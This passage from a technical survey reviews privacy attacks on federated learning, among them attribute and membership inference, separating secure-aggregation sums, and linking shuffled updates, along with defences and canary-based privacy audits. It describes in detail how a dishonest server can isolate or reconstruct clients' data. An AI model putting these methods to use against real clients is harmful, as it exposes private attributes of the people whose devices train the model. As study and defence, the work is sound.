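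They tested this explanation with accents. The attack identified each of ten accents with at least 90% accuracy. After the researchers trained the shared model on 137 recordings covering those accents, the attack's accuracy was no more than 20% for any of them. Five accents that the model had not encountered remained easy to identify. If the same thing happens over the rounds of federated training, a client's first few updates would reveal its owner's accent most clearly, and an observer would learn less from the later ones.

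## Other simulated attacks that use many rounds

In the speech experiment, extra updates helped the attacker mainly because averaging them removed noise. Other simulated attacks also improve over many rounds, but often for different reasons. Several ordinary updates together can reveal the model a client would have trained on its own. A dishonest server can also use extra rounds to make a client reveal more.

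*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks that infer a private attribute of every record a client holds, such as each person's gender in census data. The shared model performs regression, meaning it predicts a number, such as a person's income. The attacker already knows the rest of each record, including the income, whereas the attacker of the speech model had no such knowledge of the client's recordings.

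### Recovering a client's own model

The attacker first estimates the client's local optimum, the model that best fits the client's own records. For each record, the attacker then tries every possible value of the private attribute and keeps the one that brings this model's prediction closest to the true income.

If the shared model is linear, the attacker can calculate the client's local optimum from ordinary updates. Suppose the model has a single parameter. In one round the server sends 0 and the client returns 0.6, a change of 0.6. In a later round the server sends 1 and the client returns 1.4, a change of 0.4. The change shrinks by 0.2 when the starting value rises by 1, so it would reach zero at a starting value of 3. The client would leave that value unchanged, so 3 is the local optimum.

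For a linear model with d parameters, the same relationship is

$$\theta^t = V(\theta^t - \theta_k^t) + \theta_k^*$$

where θᵗ is the model that client k receives, θₖᵗ is the model it returns, and θₖ* is its local optimum. The matrix V depends on the client's data, the learning rate and the number of local steps, so it is the same in every round. For each parameter, the attacker has d + 1 unknowns: the d entries in one row of V and one entry of θₖ*. Each exchange of models supplies one equation per parameter. An attacker who observes d + 1 sufficiently different exchanges can therefore solve for the local optimum exactly. This requires full-batch training, in which the client computes every gradient from all its records, because any smaller batch makes the update partly random.

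The attacker generally needs d + 1 exchanges to determine the local optimum, and further exchanges add nothing. With averaging, the attacker's knowledge grows gradually instead. Diana and colleagues also constructed a case in which no attacker could succeed with many fewer than d exchanges, because the client's data affect only one more parameter in each round. A linear model with 11 parameters requires 12 exchanges. A neural network with 250,000 parameters would require far too many, and its updates do not follow the linear equation.

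When the client trains on small batches, each update contains random error, so the attacker collects more than d + 1 exchanges and fits V and θₖ* to them by ordinary least squares. Diana and colleagues derive an upper bound on the squared distance between the estimate and the true local optimum. This bound falls as 1/n with n exchanges, so the bound on the distance itself falls as 1/√n, as in the square-root rule.

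Their proof has a gap, however. It relies on a standard result for regressions whose noise is independent of the explanatory variables, but here the explanatory variable, the client's movement θᵗ − θₖᵗ, contains the same batch noise. This biases the estimate. In the one-parameter example, suppose the models the client receives have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and batch noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects each movement. The estimate then settles at 2.6 instead of 3, no matter how many exchanges the attacker collects. The attacker can avoid this bias by instead predicting the movement from the received model and finding where the predicted movement is zero. The error of that estimate does fall as 1/√n. Privacy noise would enter the regression as batch noise does, so this attacker could average it away too, as long as clipping did not distort the updates.

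Even an attacker who knows the local optimum exactly will get some records wrong. For a private attribute with two values, coded 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records and θₛ is the attribute's coefficient, meaning how much the prediction changes with the attribute. A wrong guess requires a prediction error of at least half the coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.5 and E is 0.01, that can happen for at most 16% of the records, so the attack is at least 84% accurate. The attack works best when the attribute strongly affects the prediction and the model fits the client's records closely.

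Tests on linear models confirmed that an attacker can reach this limit without interfering. Clients trained for 300 rounds in batches of 32, and the attacker used only d + 1 of the exchanges. The attack was 59.1%, 56.6% and 94.1% accurate on three datasets, within 0.1 percentage points of an attack that used the true local optimum. The remaining rounds helped only by giving the attacker more exchanges to choose from. The attacker compared ten million random sets of d + 1 exchanges and picked the one whose equations were least sensitive to small errors.

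### A server that keeps training the client's model

For neural networks, Diana and colleagues' passive attacker instead uses the last model that the client returned as its estimate of the local optimum. The passive results therefore do not measure the benefit of combining updates, although the attacker could have stored those from all 100 rounds.

Their active attacker is a server that breaks the protocol. After the normal training ends, it sends the client a version of the client's own last model, adjusted with Adam, a common optimisation method, instead of the shared model. The client trains this model further on its own data and returns it, and the server repeats the process for 10 or 50 rounds. Because the model no longer receives other clients' updates, it moves towards the client's local optimum.

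The baseline was an older gradient-matching attack. The attacker searches for the private attributes that would produce gradients pointing in nearly the same direction as the client's real updates, adding up the similarity over a chosen set of rounds.

| Attack | Income-L | Income-A | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, passive | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient matching, 50 active rounds | 60.2% | 53.4% | 87.3% |
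| Estimated local optimum, passive | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Estimated local optimum, 10 active rounds | 82.0% | 63.5% | 95.9% |
| Estimated local optimum, 50 active rounds | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| True local optimum | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

*Accuracy without privacy noise, from Diana and colleagues. The private attribute is gender in the two income datasets and smoking in Medical.*

After fifty rounds of interference, the attack was almost exactly as accurate as it would be with the true local optimum. On Medical, the passive attack was already within a percentage point of that limit, so interference made little difference. Gradient matching gained nothing from the extra rounds, except in an unrealistic version that chose its rounds by checking the attack's accuracy. That version improved from 71.4% to 80.7% on Income-L after 10 active rounds, but did not improve further after 50.

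The way Diana and colleagues divided Income-L's 15,982 records from Louisiana makes the gain on that dataset less alarming. They gave five clients mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other five mostly low-earning men and high-earning women. At the setting used for the table, about 90% of a client's records fit its pattern, so an attacker who knew the pattern could guess gender from income alone with about 90% accuracy. Much of the rise from 75% to 94% may come from learning which pattern the client has. Isolating the client exposes its pattern, which normal training hides by averaging clients with opposite patterns.

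Income-A gives better evidence that extra rounds reveal individual records. Each of its 51 clients holds a random fifth of the records from one US state, Puerto Rico or a similar census region, and the attack's accuracy still rose by 22 points. However, Diana and colleagues gave the server an advantage by tuning the active attack over 50 trials to minimise the client's training error, which a real server could not normally see.

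These results may not apply to the speech model, which sorts recordings into categories. In preliminary tests on classification, Diana and colleagues found that gradient matching worked better than attacks on the model.

### The same attacks with privacy noise

Diana and colleagues repeated the neural-network attacks with record-level differential privacy at ε = 1. They set δ to 0.00001 for Income-L and Medical and to 0.000001 for Income-A.

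| Attack on the estimated local optimum | Income-L | Income-A | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 48.7% | 58.1% | 94.2% |
| 10 active rounds | 62.0% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 active rounds | 71.4% | 57.3% | 94.3% |
| True local optimum | 79.3% | 58.5% | 94.3% |

*Accuracy with record-level noise, from Diana and colleagues. The attacks targeted one randomly chosen client, so the values are not directly comparable with those in the previous table.*

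On Income-A, the noise removed the benefit of extra rounds. On Income-L, it kept the passive attack at chance accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the server continued to interfere. This difference makes sense if the attacker on Income-L mainly learns the client's overall pattern. Record-level noise doesn't hide a pattern that hundreds of records share, just as it doesn't hide the gender of a phone's owner. The pattern pushes the isolated model in the same direction every round, while the noise changes.

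Most of the attacker's success on Medical presumably comes from a general link between smoking and medical charges, which differential privacy does not hide, so the high accuracy does not mean that the noise failed. Diana and colleagues also report plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy, so part of the score may come from guessing the more common answer.

The additional rounds also use up privacy budget. Diana and colleagues do not say whether ε = 1 includes them. If they set the noise for the planned 100 rounds, another 50 would raise μ, the measure of privacy loss for Gaussian noise, by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%.

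### Membership attacks over many rounds

Researchers have studied the effect of repeated updates on membership inference for longer than on attribute inference. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, attacked an image classifier using the model from several rounds. They computed a record's gradients, loss and other quantities on each round's model and gave them all to one attack network. A server that passively observed each client's updates identified members with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for an attack on a finished, publicly available model of the same type. Nasr and colleagues call repeated updates on the same data a key factor in the attack's success, although these two tests also differed in other ways. When the server isolated one client from the others, as in the active attack by Diana and colleagues, accuracy rose to 87.3%.

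Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, inferred both membership and properties of the training data. They showed that a participant could detect when a certain person first appeared in another participant's photographs. The extra rounds here help show when the data changed, rather than making an inference about a fixed property more certain, so averaging them would blur the time of the change. They also tried adding noise to protect all of a participant's data, but the shared model failed to learn with so few participants.

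The membership attack by Zhu and colleagues, which became more successful for about 200 rounds and then declined, averages a score over rounds. They prove that every record this average marks as a member would also exceed the same threshold in at least one round, because an average cannot be greater than its largest term. So at a fixed threshold, averaging finds no members that the separate rounds would all miss, but it does prevent false alarms. If a non-member has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold in each of 300 independent rounds, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once, while its average will almost certainly stay below the threshold.

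The shape of Zhu and colleagues' curve of detection rate over rounds is more reliable than its height. They describe a detection rate above 40% at round 200, twice that of an attack that averages plain cosine similarities. Their main results, after 300 rounds, show rates of 67% and 69% on two image classifiers, only 1.2 and 1.6 times those of the cosine-averaging attack. Since detection fell after round 200, the two sets of figures probably come from different settings.

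Zhu and colleagues tested six defences, including noise. Their appendix describes clipping each client's update and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.5, but gives no ε. They scored each defence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for an accurate model and a low detection rate. Against their attack on the classifier ResNet18, noise scored 0.30. Training on a random part of the client's data in each pass scored 0.44, and randomly cropping, rotating or otherwise altering the images scored 0.57. Both methods reduce how often a client trains on exactly the same image, which should limit what accumulates over rounds. Altering images tends to make a classifier more accurate on new images, which also raises the score.

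These tests do not establish how noise changes the value of extra rounds. For another classifier, AlexNet, the averaged cosine was a far stronger attack than the cosine without averaging when there was no defence. Under noise it was weaker, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.30 (lower scores mean stronger attacks). Zhu and colleagues do not explain this reversal or define exactly which rounds the unaveraged version uses.

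### An attack on the last layer

*An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) describes a more recent attack that reduces each round to one number, the length of the gradient of a record's error with respect to the model's last layer. This gradient tends to be short for a record the model has already learned, because the model needs little further change to fit it. The attacker collects these lengths over all rounds and uses a shadow model to train a simple classifier to recognise the sequences that members produce.

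With three clients, a passive server identified members with 89% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs after 10 rounds and 71% on shopping records after 20. A server that isolated the target reached 93% and 72%, and a client that saw only the shared models reached 73% and 67%. On the shopping records, the gap between members' and non-members' gradients widened with every round. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez did not test the attack with fewer rounds, so the last round alone might have worked nearly as well as all the rounds together. They did not test any defences.

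Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez also found an error in the code of a competing attack, CS-MIA (Gu and colleagues, 2022), that could exaggerate the benefit of many rounds. CS-MIA follows the model's confidence in a record from round to round. The code shuffled the records separately in each round, so a sequence labelled "member" could combine confidence values from several members. A record that is easy to classify in one round is usually easy in all of them, which limits how much an attacker gains from extra rounds. If the code built the test data in the same way, it removed that limit. In the illustrative model with fixed variation, mixing clients in this way would raise accuracy after 100 updates from 78% to 89%. When Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez wrote their own version without the error, CS-MIA performed less well than Gu and colleagues had reported, though it still identified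 members with 87% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

To infer an attribute, the attacker computes the sequence of gradient lengths once for each possible value and gives all the sequences to the classifier. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez tested this on measurements of breast tumours, with 100 training records per client and 10 rounds. The private attribute was whether a tumour's area was large or small, and the attack was 90% accurate. This is weak evidence that the updates leak the attribute, because the attacker also knew the tumour's radius and perimeter and could have estimated its area from those alone. The reported accuracy, precision and recall also imply that about 78% of the records belonged to the same group, so always guessing that group would have been about 78% accurate.

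### When more rounds help

None of these simulations varied the number of passively observed updates while the client added noise to protect a trait of its whole dataset. The speech experiment is still the closest test of the phone's situation, but the other attacks help explain which rounds are useful and when an attacker has seen enough.

The best rounds to attack depend on whether the attacker examines updates or models. When Diana and colleagues started the active attacks at different points in training, gradient matching worked better early, while the attack on the estimated local optimum worked slightly better late. Updates shrink during training, while the model comes to hold more information about the data. This would also explain why the attack by Zhu and colleagues, which uses updates, weakened late in training, while the one by Zari and colleagues, which uses the model's confidence,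 improved.

Large local datasets can protect individual records. In a test with four clients, the accuracy of gradient matching fell from 60% to chance when each client's dataset grew from 64 records to 256. Each record then contributes a quarter as much to the average gradient. If the amount of independent noise stays the same, an attacker would need sixteen times as many updates to compensate, under the square-root rule. The attack on the local optimum also worked better against clients with less data, because a model can fit a small dataset more closely. But the membership attack by Zhu and colleagues remained effective as clients' datasets grew to several thousand images. A large dataset also does little to hide a trait that all its records share, such as the gender of a phone's owner.

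Further rounds stop helping once the attacker has learned everything the chosen method can extract. Against a linear model, an attacker can reach that point after d + 1 exchanges, and on Medical the last returned model was nearly enough. To improve further, the attacker would need a better method or more background knowledge about the client's records.

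## When the observer sees only sums or unnamed updates

Most of the attackers described so far received each update separately and knew which client had sent it. A system can hide either the individual updates or their senders. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. A shuffler, an intermediary between the clients and the server, forwards the updates separately but removes the clients' names. Both measures protect a client better in one round than over many.

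### Separating the sums

Suppose three phones, A, B and C, train a model two at a time. The attacker wants to project each phone's update onto the direction that separates women from men. Projecting the sum of two updates gives the sum of their projections, so the attacker can compute that sum without seeing either update separately.

In the first round, A and B have a total projection of 0.3. Countless pairs of numbers add up to 0.3, so the observer learns little about either phone. In the second round, B and C have a total of −0.6, and in the third, A and C have a total of 0.5. Each phone appears in two of the three totals, so adding the totals and halving the result gives 0.1 for all three phones together. Subtracting the −0.6 for B and C leaves 0.7 for A. Subtracting the other two totals in the same way gives −0.4 for B and −0.2 for C.

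So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, use this pattern of participation to show that protecting every single round is not enough. The calculation is exact only if each phone contributes the same amount every time, which is nearly true when the shared model has almost stopped changing or the server keeps sending out the same model. Otherwise the attacker has to estimate each client's average contribution. With N clients, the sum in round r is

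$$b_r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{r,i}\,x_i + e_r$$

where A is 1 if client i took part in round r and 0 if it did not, xᵢ is the client's average contribution, and the error eᵣ collects everything that varied in that round. An attacker with at least N sufficiently different sums can solve for all the xᵢ by least squares. If the same clients take part in every round, the equations are all the same and more rounds reveal only their total.

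*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) introduced this attack. It also showed that a server that doesn't know who took part can work out the participation pattern from summary statistics that systems collect to monitor devices. The attack worked best when the server held the shared model fixed and often failed when the model changed every round.

### What hiding in a sum costs the attacker

Suppose each phone's projection varies between rounds with standard deviation s. The estimate for A combines three totals, each containing two phones' noise, and halves the result, so its variance is 6s²/4, or 1.5s². An attacker who saw A's two updates separately could average them and get a variance of 0.5s². Hiding the phones in pairs therefore triples the number of rounds the attacker needs.

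Larger groups hide a client better. The table below applies the earlier illustrative model to 50 clients, with a random ten taking part in each round, and compares three attackers. The first sees every update separately. The second solves the equations. The third compares the average sum in rounds that included the client with the average in rounds that did not.

| Rounds | Updates from the client | Sees each update | Solves the equations | Compares rounds with and without the client |
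|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 65% | No unique solution | 54% |
| 100 | 20 | 71% | 54% | 56% |
| 300 | 60 | 83% | 60% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 96% | 69% | 69% |

*Approximate accuracy of the gender guess in the illustrative model, with d = 1 and s = 4.*

After 300 rounds with secure aggregation, sixty updates are only as useful to an attacker as about five seen separately. This delays the attack considerably but does not stop it. A client is not safe during the first N rounds either, because an attacker can guess slightly better than chance long before the equations have a unique solution.

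How quickly a server can separate the clients' models depends on how it selects clients. So and colleagues prove that if the server picks a fixed number of clients at random, and that number is neither a tiny share of the total nor nearly all of it, N rounds are almost certainly enough to recover every client's model. The proof assumes that the clients' models don't change.

They also tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits whose training had nearly converged. With 40 clients, eight per round and 40 rounds of sums, the average squared error of the recovered models was 0.17% of their squared length, or an error of about 4% of a model's length. Late in training, a client's update may be shorter than this error, in which case the server could have recovered little beyond the shared model it already had.

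### Recovering one feature instead of a whole update

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, developed PROLIN, a version of the attack that recovers only what the attacker needs. In each round, the server uses its own data to compute updates with and without the property of interest, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier reduces each update to a weighted sum of its parameters, a linear feature much like the gender projection. The server computes this feature for the sum of the clients' updates and solves the equations for each client's average feature. It then looks for the assignment of the property to clients that best explains the features from all rounds.

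The older method recovers each client's average update first and classifies it afterwards. If the feature were the same in every round, ordinary least squares would give the same feature values whether the feature was computed before or after recovery, because both steps are linear, so PROLIN's advantage must come from other choices. It applies each round's feature to that round's sum, so it can adapt as the model changes. It also gives more weight to rounds in which the feature separates the two groups well, and uses ridge regression, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.

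Kerkouche and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers that 50 clients trained for 300 rounds, with a fifth of the clients taking part in each round. Five clients had the property that the server was trying to detect. In one set of tests, the property was having a particular image in the training data. In the others, it was misbehaving, either by reversing the update before sending it or by training the model to make more errors.

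The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that have the property with the share of clients with the property that the attack finds. A perfect attack scores 1, and flagging all 50 clients would score 0.18. PROLIN's lowest score in any scenario was 0.69, and the older method's was 0.56. But the older method was sometimes better. When clients that each held 50 images trained the model to make more errors, the older method found all of them without a false alarm, while PROLIN scored 0.76.

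PROLIN generally became more accurate with more rounds and settled after roughly 2N rounds, or 100. Kerkouche and colleagues say that any method needs at least N rounds to settle, but an attack can succeed earlier. In one membership test, the older method scored best at round 20, with 0.83, and then quickly became less accurate. Early gradients are larger, so a single image affects them more.

These attacks become less effective as the number of clients grows relative to the number of rounds. When Kerkouche and colleagues went from 50 to 200 clients without adding rounds, the older method's score for detecting clients that trained the model to make errors fell from 1.00 to 0.21, while PROLIN's fell less. For a group of hospitals, N rounds is a short training run. But with millions of phones that each take part once or a few times, the server never collects enough equations to separate them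 all.

None of these tests involved a demographic attribute, though *Gradient Disaggregation* included a racial attribute in photographs of faces. Larger local datasets made membership harder to detect but had less effect on detecting misbehaviour, which changes the whole update. Gender also affects the whole update, though much more subtly than reversing it does, so the misbehaviour tests are probably a better guide than the membership tests to inferring the gender of a phone's owner.

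The tests did not include privacy noise either. If every sum contains enough noise, the server cannot weaken the guarantee by solving the equations. When 1,000 clients share the noise as in the earlier example, a client that joins twenty rounds has a total ε of 1.8, whatever the server does with the sums. This guarantee depends on how many rounds the client joins. Secure aggregation without noise has no ε.

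### Measuring the information in a sum

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, asked how far the other clients' updates can take the place of added noise. They measured the leak by mutual information, which is how much the sum reduces an observer's uncertainty about one client's update, averaged over all possible outcomes. For N clients that each compute a gradient from B records, the information that one round reveals is at most

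$$\frac{d^*}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right) + \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}$$

Here d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and C is a constant that is zero if the gradients follow a normal distribution. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N.

With 100 clients and normally distributed gradients, the limit is about 0.007 bits for each direction. If the gradients vary in 1,000 directions, the limit for the whole update is about 7 bits. Gender is one bit, so the sum could reveal it without exceeding that limit. The limit is reassuring only if the gender signal lies in a few directions and the attacker has few rounds.

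The per-round limits add up, so the limit for a whole training run grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The measured leak also rose with more rounds in experiments by Elkordy and colleagues. They estimated that when 20 clients trained an image classifier, the sum of their updates revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch.

Their proof assumes that all the clients' records come from the same distribution, so that other clients' gradients hide a client's gradient as random noise would. This assumption fails when the phones' owners differ in gender. Each phone then has its own average contribution, which repeats across rounds, and the attacks on sums exploit this. The main result also assumes that every client takes part in every round, so the equations could never separate the clients' contributions.

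*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out another weakness of mutual information. It measures average leakage, while differential privacy limits the worst case. A system that completely exposed one client in a thousand and revealed nothing about the rest would leak very little on average.

In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) extended the limit to a server that can request several overlapping sums in the same round. They wanted to find out which clients had breached a licence by training a language model on watermarked documents, which carry a hidden statistical signal. For each client, the server requests five sums that include the client and five that leave it out, then subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first. The other clients' updates cancel on average, which leaves a noisy estimate of the client's own update.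 The owner of the documents then scores how much this estimate strengthens the watermark in the shared model, and combines the scores from all rounds.

The gap between the scores of guilty and innocent clients grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in the averaging attack on the phone. In the main tests, with ten clients and five rounds, FedAttr identified all three guilty clients and flagged no others. It was less reliable when the clients had very different data.

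Zhang, Guo and Huang prove that the information in each estimate is at most of order d*/N per round, and conclude that their method preserves the privacy of secure aggregation. Their own results give reason to doubt this conclusion, because a watermark detector applied to the same estimates determined one fact about every client without error. A classifier for another trait could replace the detector.

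The limit also covers only the finished estimate for one client, not everything the server sees. For ten clients, the server requests 100 sums per round, which gives it 100 equations in ten unknown updates. It could almost certainly solve them exactly within a single round. An ordinary secure aggregation protocol avoids this problem because it releases only one sum per round.

### Keeping clients together

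So and colleagues propose a defence that prevents the equations from separating individual clients. The server divides the clients into fixed batches, and the members of a batch either all take part in a round or all stay out. With eight clients in batches of two and four clients per round, the server can choose any two of the four batches, which gives six combinations. However many sums it collects, it can work out only the total for each pair. So and colleagues prove that any selection rule with this guarantee must group clients in this way.

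The main drawback is slower training. If one member of a batch is offline, the whole batch is left out, and if too few batches are complete, the server skips the round. The table shows the effect for 120 clients with 12 in each round.

| Batch size | Rounds skipped if each client is offline 30% of the time | Accuracy, similar data on all clients | Accuracy, mostly one class per client |
|---|---|---|---|
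| 1 (random selection) | Almost none | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 1% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 30% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 | 87% | 55.7% | 37.7% |

*Skipped rounds calculated from the formula in So and colleagues. The accuracies are their results on CIFAR-10 photographs, with clients offline between 10% and 50% of the time.*

Batches of up to six did not reduce accuracy in this experiment. Batches of 12, which allow only ten fixed groups, slowed training so much that accuracy fell by seven to nine percentage points.

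If all clients drop out equally often, grouping gives each the same expected number of turns. Otherwise, a reliable client loses turns whenever an unreliable member of its batch is missing. The server partly compensates by giving priority to the available client with the fewest turns so far. In the experiments, participation was more even with this rule than under plain random selection.

The defence hides who contributed what within a batch, but the batch's total still repeats from round to round. By averaging the total across rounds, the server could learn roughly how many members are women. If five out of six are, guessing "woman" for each member is right 83% of the time, and if all of them are, the batch has no protection. A client also loses its protection if all the other members of its batch help the server, because they can subtract their own updates from the total.

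### Linking updates without names

After a shuffler removes the names, an attacker must work out which updates came from the same phone before averaging them. Riya and colleagues tested whether a server can group updates by client in this way when clients add noise. They simulated 200 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 50 rounds, so a typical client sent five updates. Most of the datasets recorded electricity use, and in the household data each client was one home.

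Clients chose their own privacy level, with ε between 0.5 and 8 per round. The server gives noisier updates less weight, so the shuffler has to send it the ε of each update. This value partially labels the update, because an observer only has to distinguish a client that always chooses ε = 8 from others that do the same.

The attacker makes synthetic pairs of clean and noisy gradients and trains a neural network to remove the noise, given the value of ε. The attacker then uses the network to clean the real updates and links each one to the update from another round whose direction is most similar. Cleaning raised the share of correct links from 18% to 76%. The cleaned gradients had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the true ones, but that was enough to recognise a client.

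Linking works because clients have different data. In a separate test on photographs, linking did no better than chance when every client had a similar mixture of classes. When the mixtures differed, 42% of the links were correct without a shuffler and 31% with one. It is unclear why the shuffler reduced accuracy, since the matching uses only the contents of the updates, which a shuffler doesn't change.

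An attacker can tolerate some wrong links. Suppose an attacker collects twenty updates that seem to come from one phone, but a quarter come from random other phones. In the illustrative model, the accuracy of the gender guess falls from 71% to about 66%. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a wrongly linked update is likely to come from a similar client, perhaps one whose owner has the same gender. If the attacker can put a name to one of the linked updates, the name applies to all of them.

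Riya and colleagues also used the cleaned updates to infer a trait of the whole client, such as whether a household used most of its electricity by day or by night. These guesses were right 78% of the time without a shuffler and 69% with one. Clients with weaker noise were more exposed. Without a shuffler, the attack was right 81% of the time for clients with ε above 4 and 41% of the time for those with ε of 1 or less.

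Their remedy, IntraShuffler, breaks up the updates by grouping clients with similar values of ε and shuffling each parameter separately within the group. If two clients send (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.1), the server might receive (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.8). The sum is (0.4, 0.9) either way, so training can continue as before. IntraShuffler reduced correct links in the test on photographs from 31% to 12%, and correct guesses about a client's trait from 69% to 33%. The prediction error for electricity use was almost the same as with an ordinary shuffler.

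Under the remedy, linking still succeeds 12% of the time, more than double the paper's own 5% baseline for random guessing among 20 clients, though Riya and colleagues describe it as nearly random. The remedy also leaves the sum for each group intact, so a server that knows which clients were in a group can still use the attacks on sums, as it could under secure aggregation. If few clients share a privacy level, the shuffler must either merge levels or work with groups too small to hide anyone.

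### Guarantees that depend on anonymity

Removing names can make a differential privacy guarantee much stronger, an effect called amplification by shuffling. Suppose 1,000 clients answer a yes-or-no question by randomised response with ε = 0.5. A server that sees the names can guess any client's true answer correctly 62% of the time. Without names, it learns only how many clients reported yes. Even if it knows the true answers of the other 999, its best guess about the last client is right only 50.3% of the time.

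The benefit of shuffling depends on strong local noise and many clients. With 20 clients and ε = 8, the noise changes almost none of the answers, so the same server would be right about 99% of the time without any names. The successful linking in the experiment by Riya and colleagues, where some clients had this ε, therefore doesn't contradict the theory of shuffling. A correctly calculated guarantee for the shuffled updates already covers later analysis, including linking.

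An analysis that treats every unnamed update as coming from a different person fails once the updates are linked. If a phone sends twenty updates, its total privacy budget must cover all twenty, even if nobody has linked them yet.

The amplification disappears if the server learns the names in some other way, for example because the shuffler works with it. Riya and colleagues acknowledge that only the guarantee from each client's own noise then remains. The phone in the opening example would lose nothing, because its guarantee never relied on anonymity. A designer who had counted on the shuffler and chosen weaker local noise would be left with a much larger total ε.

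## Privacy audits: every intermediate model or only the last

A privacy budget limits how much any observer could learn, but a real attacker may learn much less. An audit estimates a lower bound on the leak. The auditor adds an artificial record or client, known as a canary, to the training, tries to detect it, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that much success. Comparing an audit that uses every intermediate version of the shared model with one that uses only the final version shows how much repeated observation adds to the leak.

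### From detection rates to epsilon

Suppose an auditor trains a model many times and includes the canary in half of the runs. A detector then flags 40% of the runs with the canary and 2% of the runs without it. If δ = 0, differential privacy allows a flag to be at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. Here it is 20 times as likely, so ε must be at least ln 20, or 3.0. A developer who had promised ε = 1 would have to look for a mistake in the proof or the code. For a detector with a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR, the estimate is

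$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

The two error rates are estimated from a limited number of trials, so a careful auditor uses the highest rates consistent with the data. This limits how large a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 canaries, its true miss rate could still be about 0.19%, so the lower bound is about 6.2 however badly the system leaks.

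Early audits trained thousands of models, which is impractical in federated learning, where one run can take days or weeks. An auditor can instead plant many canaries in a single run and treat each one as a separate trial. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how this approach developed. Canaries in the same run can interfere with one another and weaken the audit. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) therefore optimise each canary to be easy to detect without disturbing the others.

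Andrew and colleagues use random canaries instead. Each canary client draws a random direction in parameter space and sends an update of the maximum permitted length in that direction whenever the server picks it. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular to each other and to every real update, so the canaries interfere little with each other or with the real updates. To check this, they compared single runs containing 1,000 canaries with sets of ten runs containing 100 canaries each. At one noise level, the median estimate of ε was 1.97 for the single runs and 1.92 for the sets of ten. At another, the medians were 1.18 and 1.16.

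At the end of training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. Theory gives the exact distribution of this cosine for a canary that never took part, so the auditor needs no runs without canaries. The auditor fits a normal distribution to the 1,000 measured cosines and finds the detection threshold that gives the highest ε. On a single noisy sum with a true ε of 1, 3 or 10, the average estimates were 0.97, 3.04 and 9.98.

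Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound. A low value means that one strong attack failed, and a better attack might still succeed. The estimate can also be too high, because the fitted curve extends far beyond the data. In an early version of the main experiment, with clipping but no noise, an observer of all the model changes could separate the canaries so easily that the fitted estimate was 51,300, while 1,000 canaries could support a lower bound of only 6.24.

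### One appearance in 2,048 rounds

The main experiment trained a model to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of the 341,000 clients and 1,000 canaries took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds. In the early version, adding the canaries changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. One observer saw how the shared model changed in every round and the other saw only the final model, but neither saw individual updates.

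| ε from the privacy analysis | Estimate from all model changes | Estimate from the final model | Rough prediction for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

*Estimates from Andrew and colleagues. The last column is a calculation from the amount of noise alone.*

Hiding the intermediate models greatly lowers the estimate, mostly because noise accumulates over the rounds. The final model is roughly the sum of all the changes, so it contains the noise of all 2,048 rounds, but the canary contributed to only one. Because the noise is independent between rounds, the total is about 45 (√2,048) times as large as the noise of one round. With ε = 100, one appearance of the canary has a μ of about 10. Dividing by 45 gives a μ of 0.22 for the final model, which the exact formula for Gaussian noise converts to ε = 0.95. When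 Andrew and colleagues repeated the final-model measurement fifty times, the middle 80% of the estimates ran from 0.81 to 1.54.

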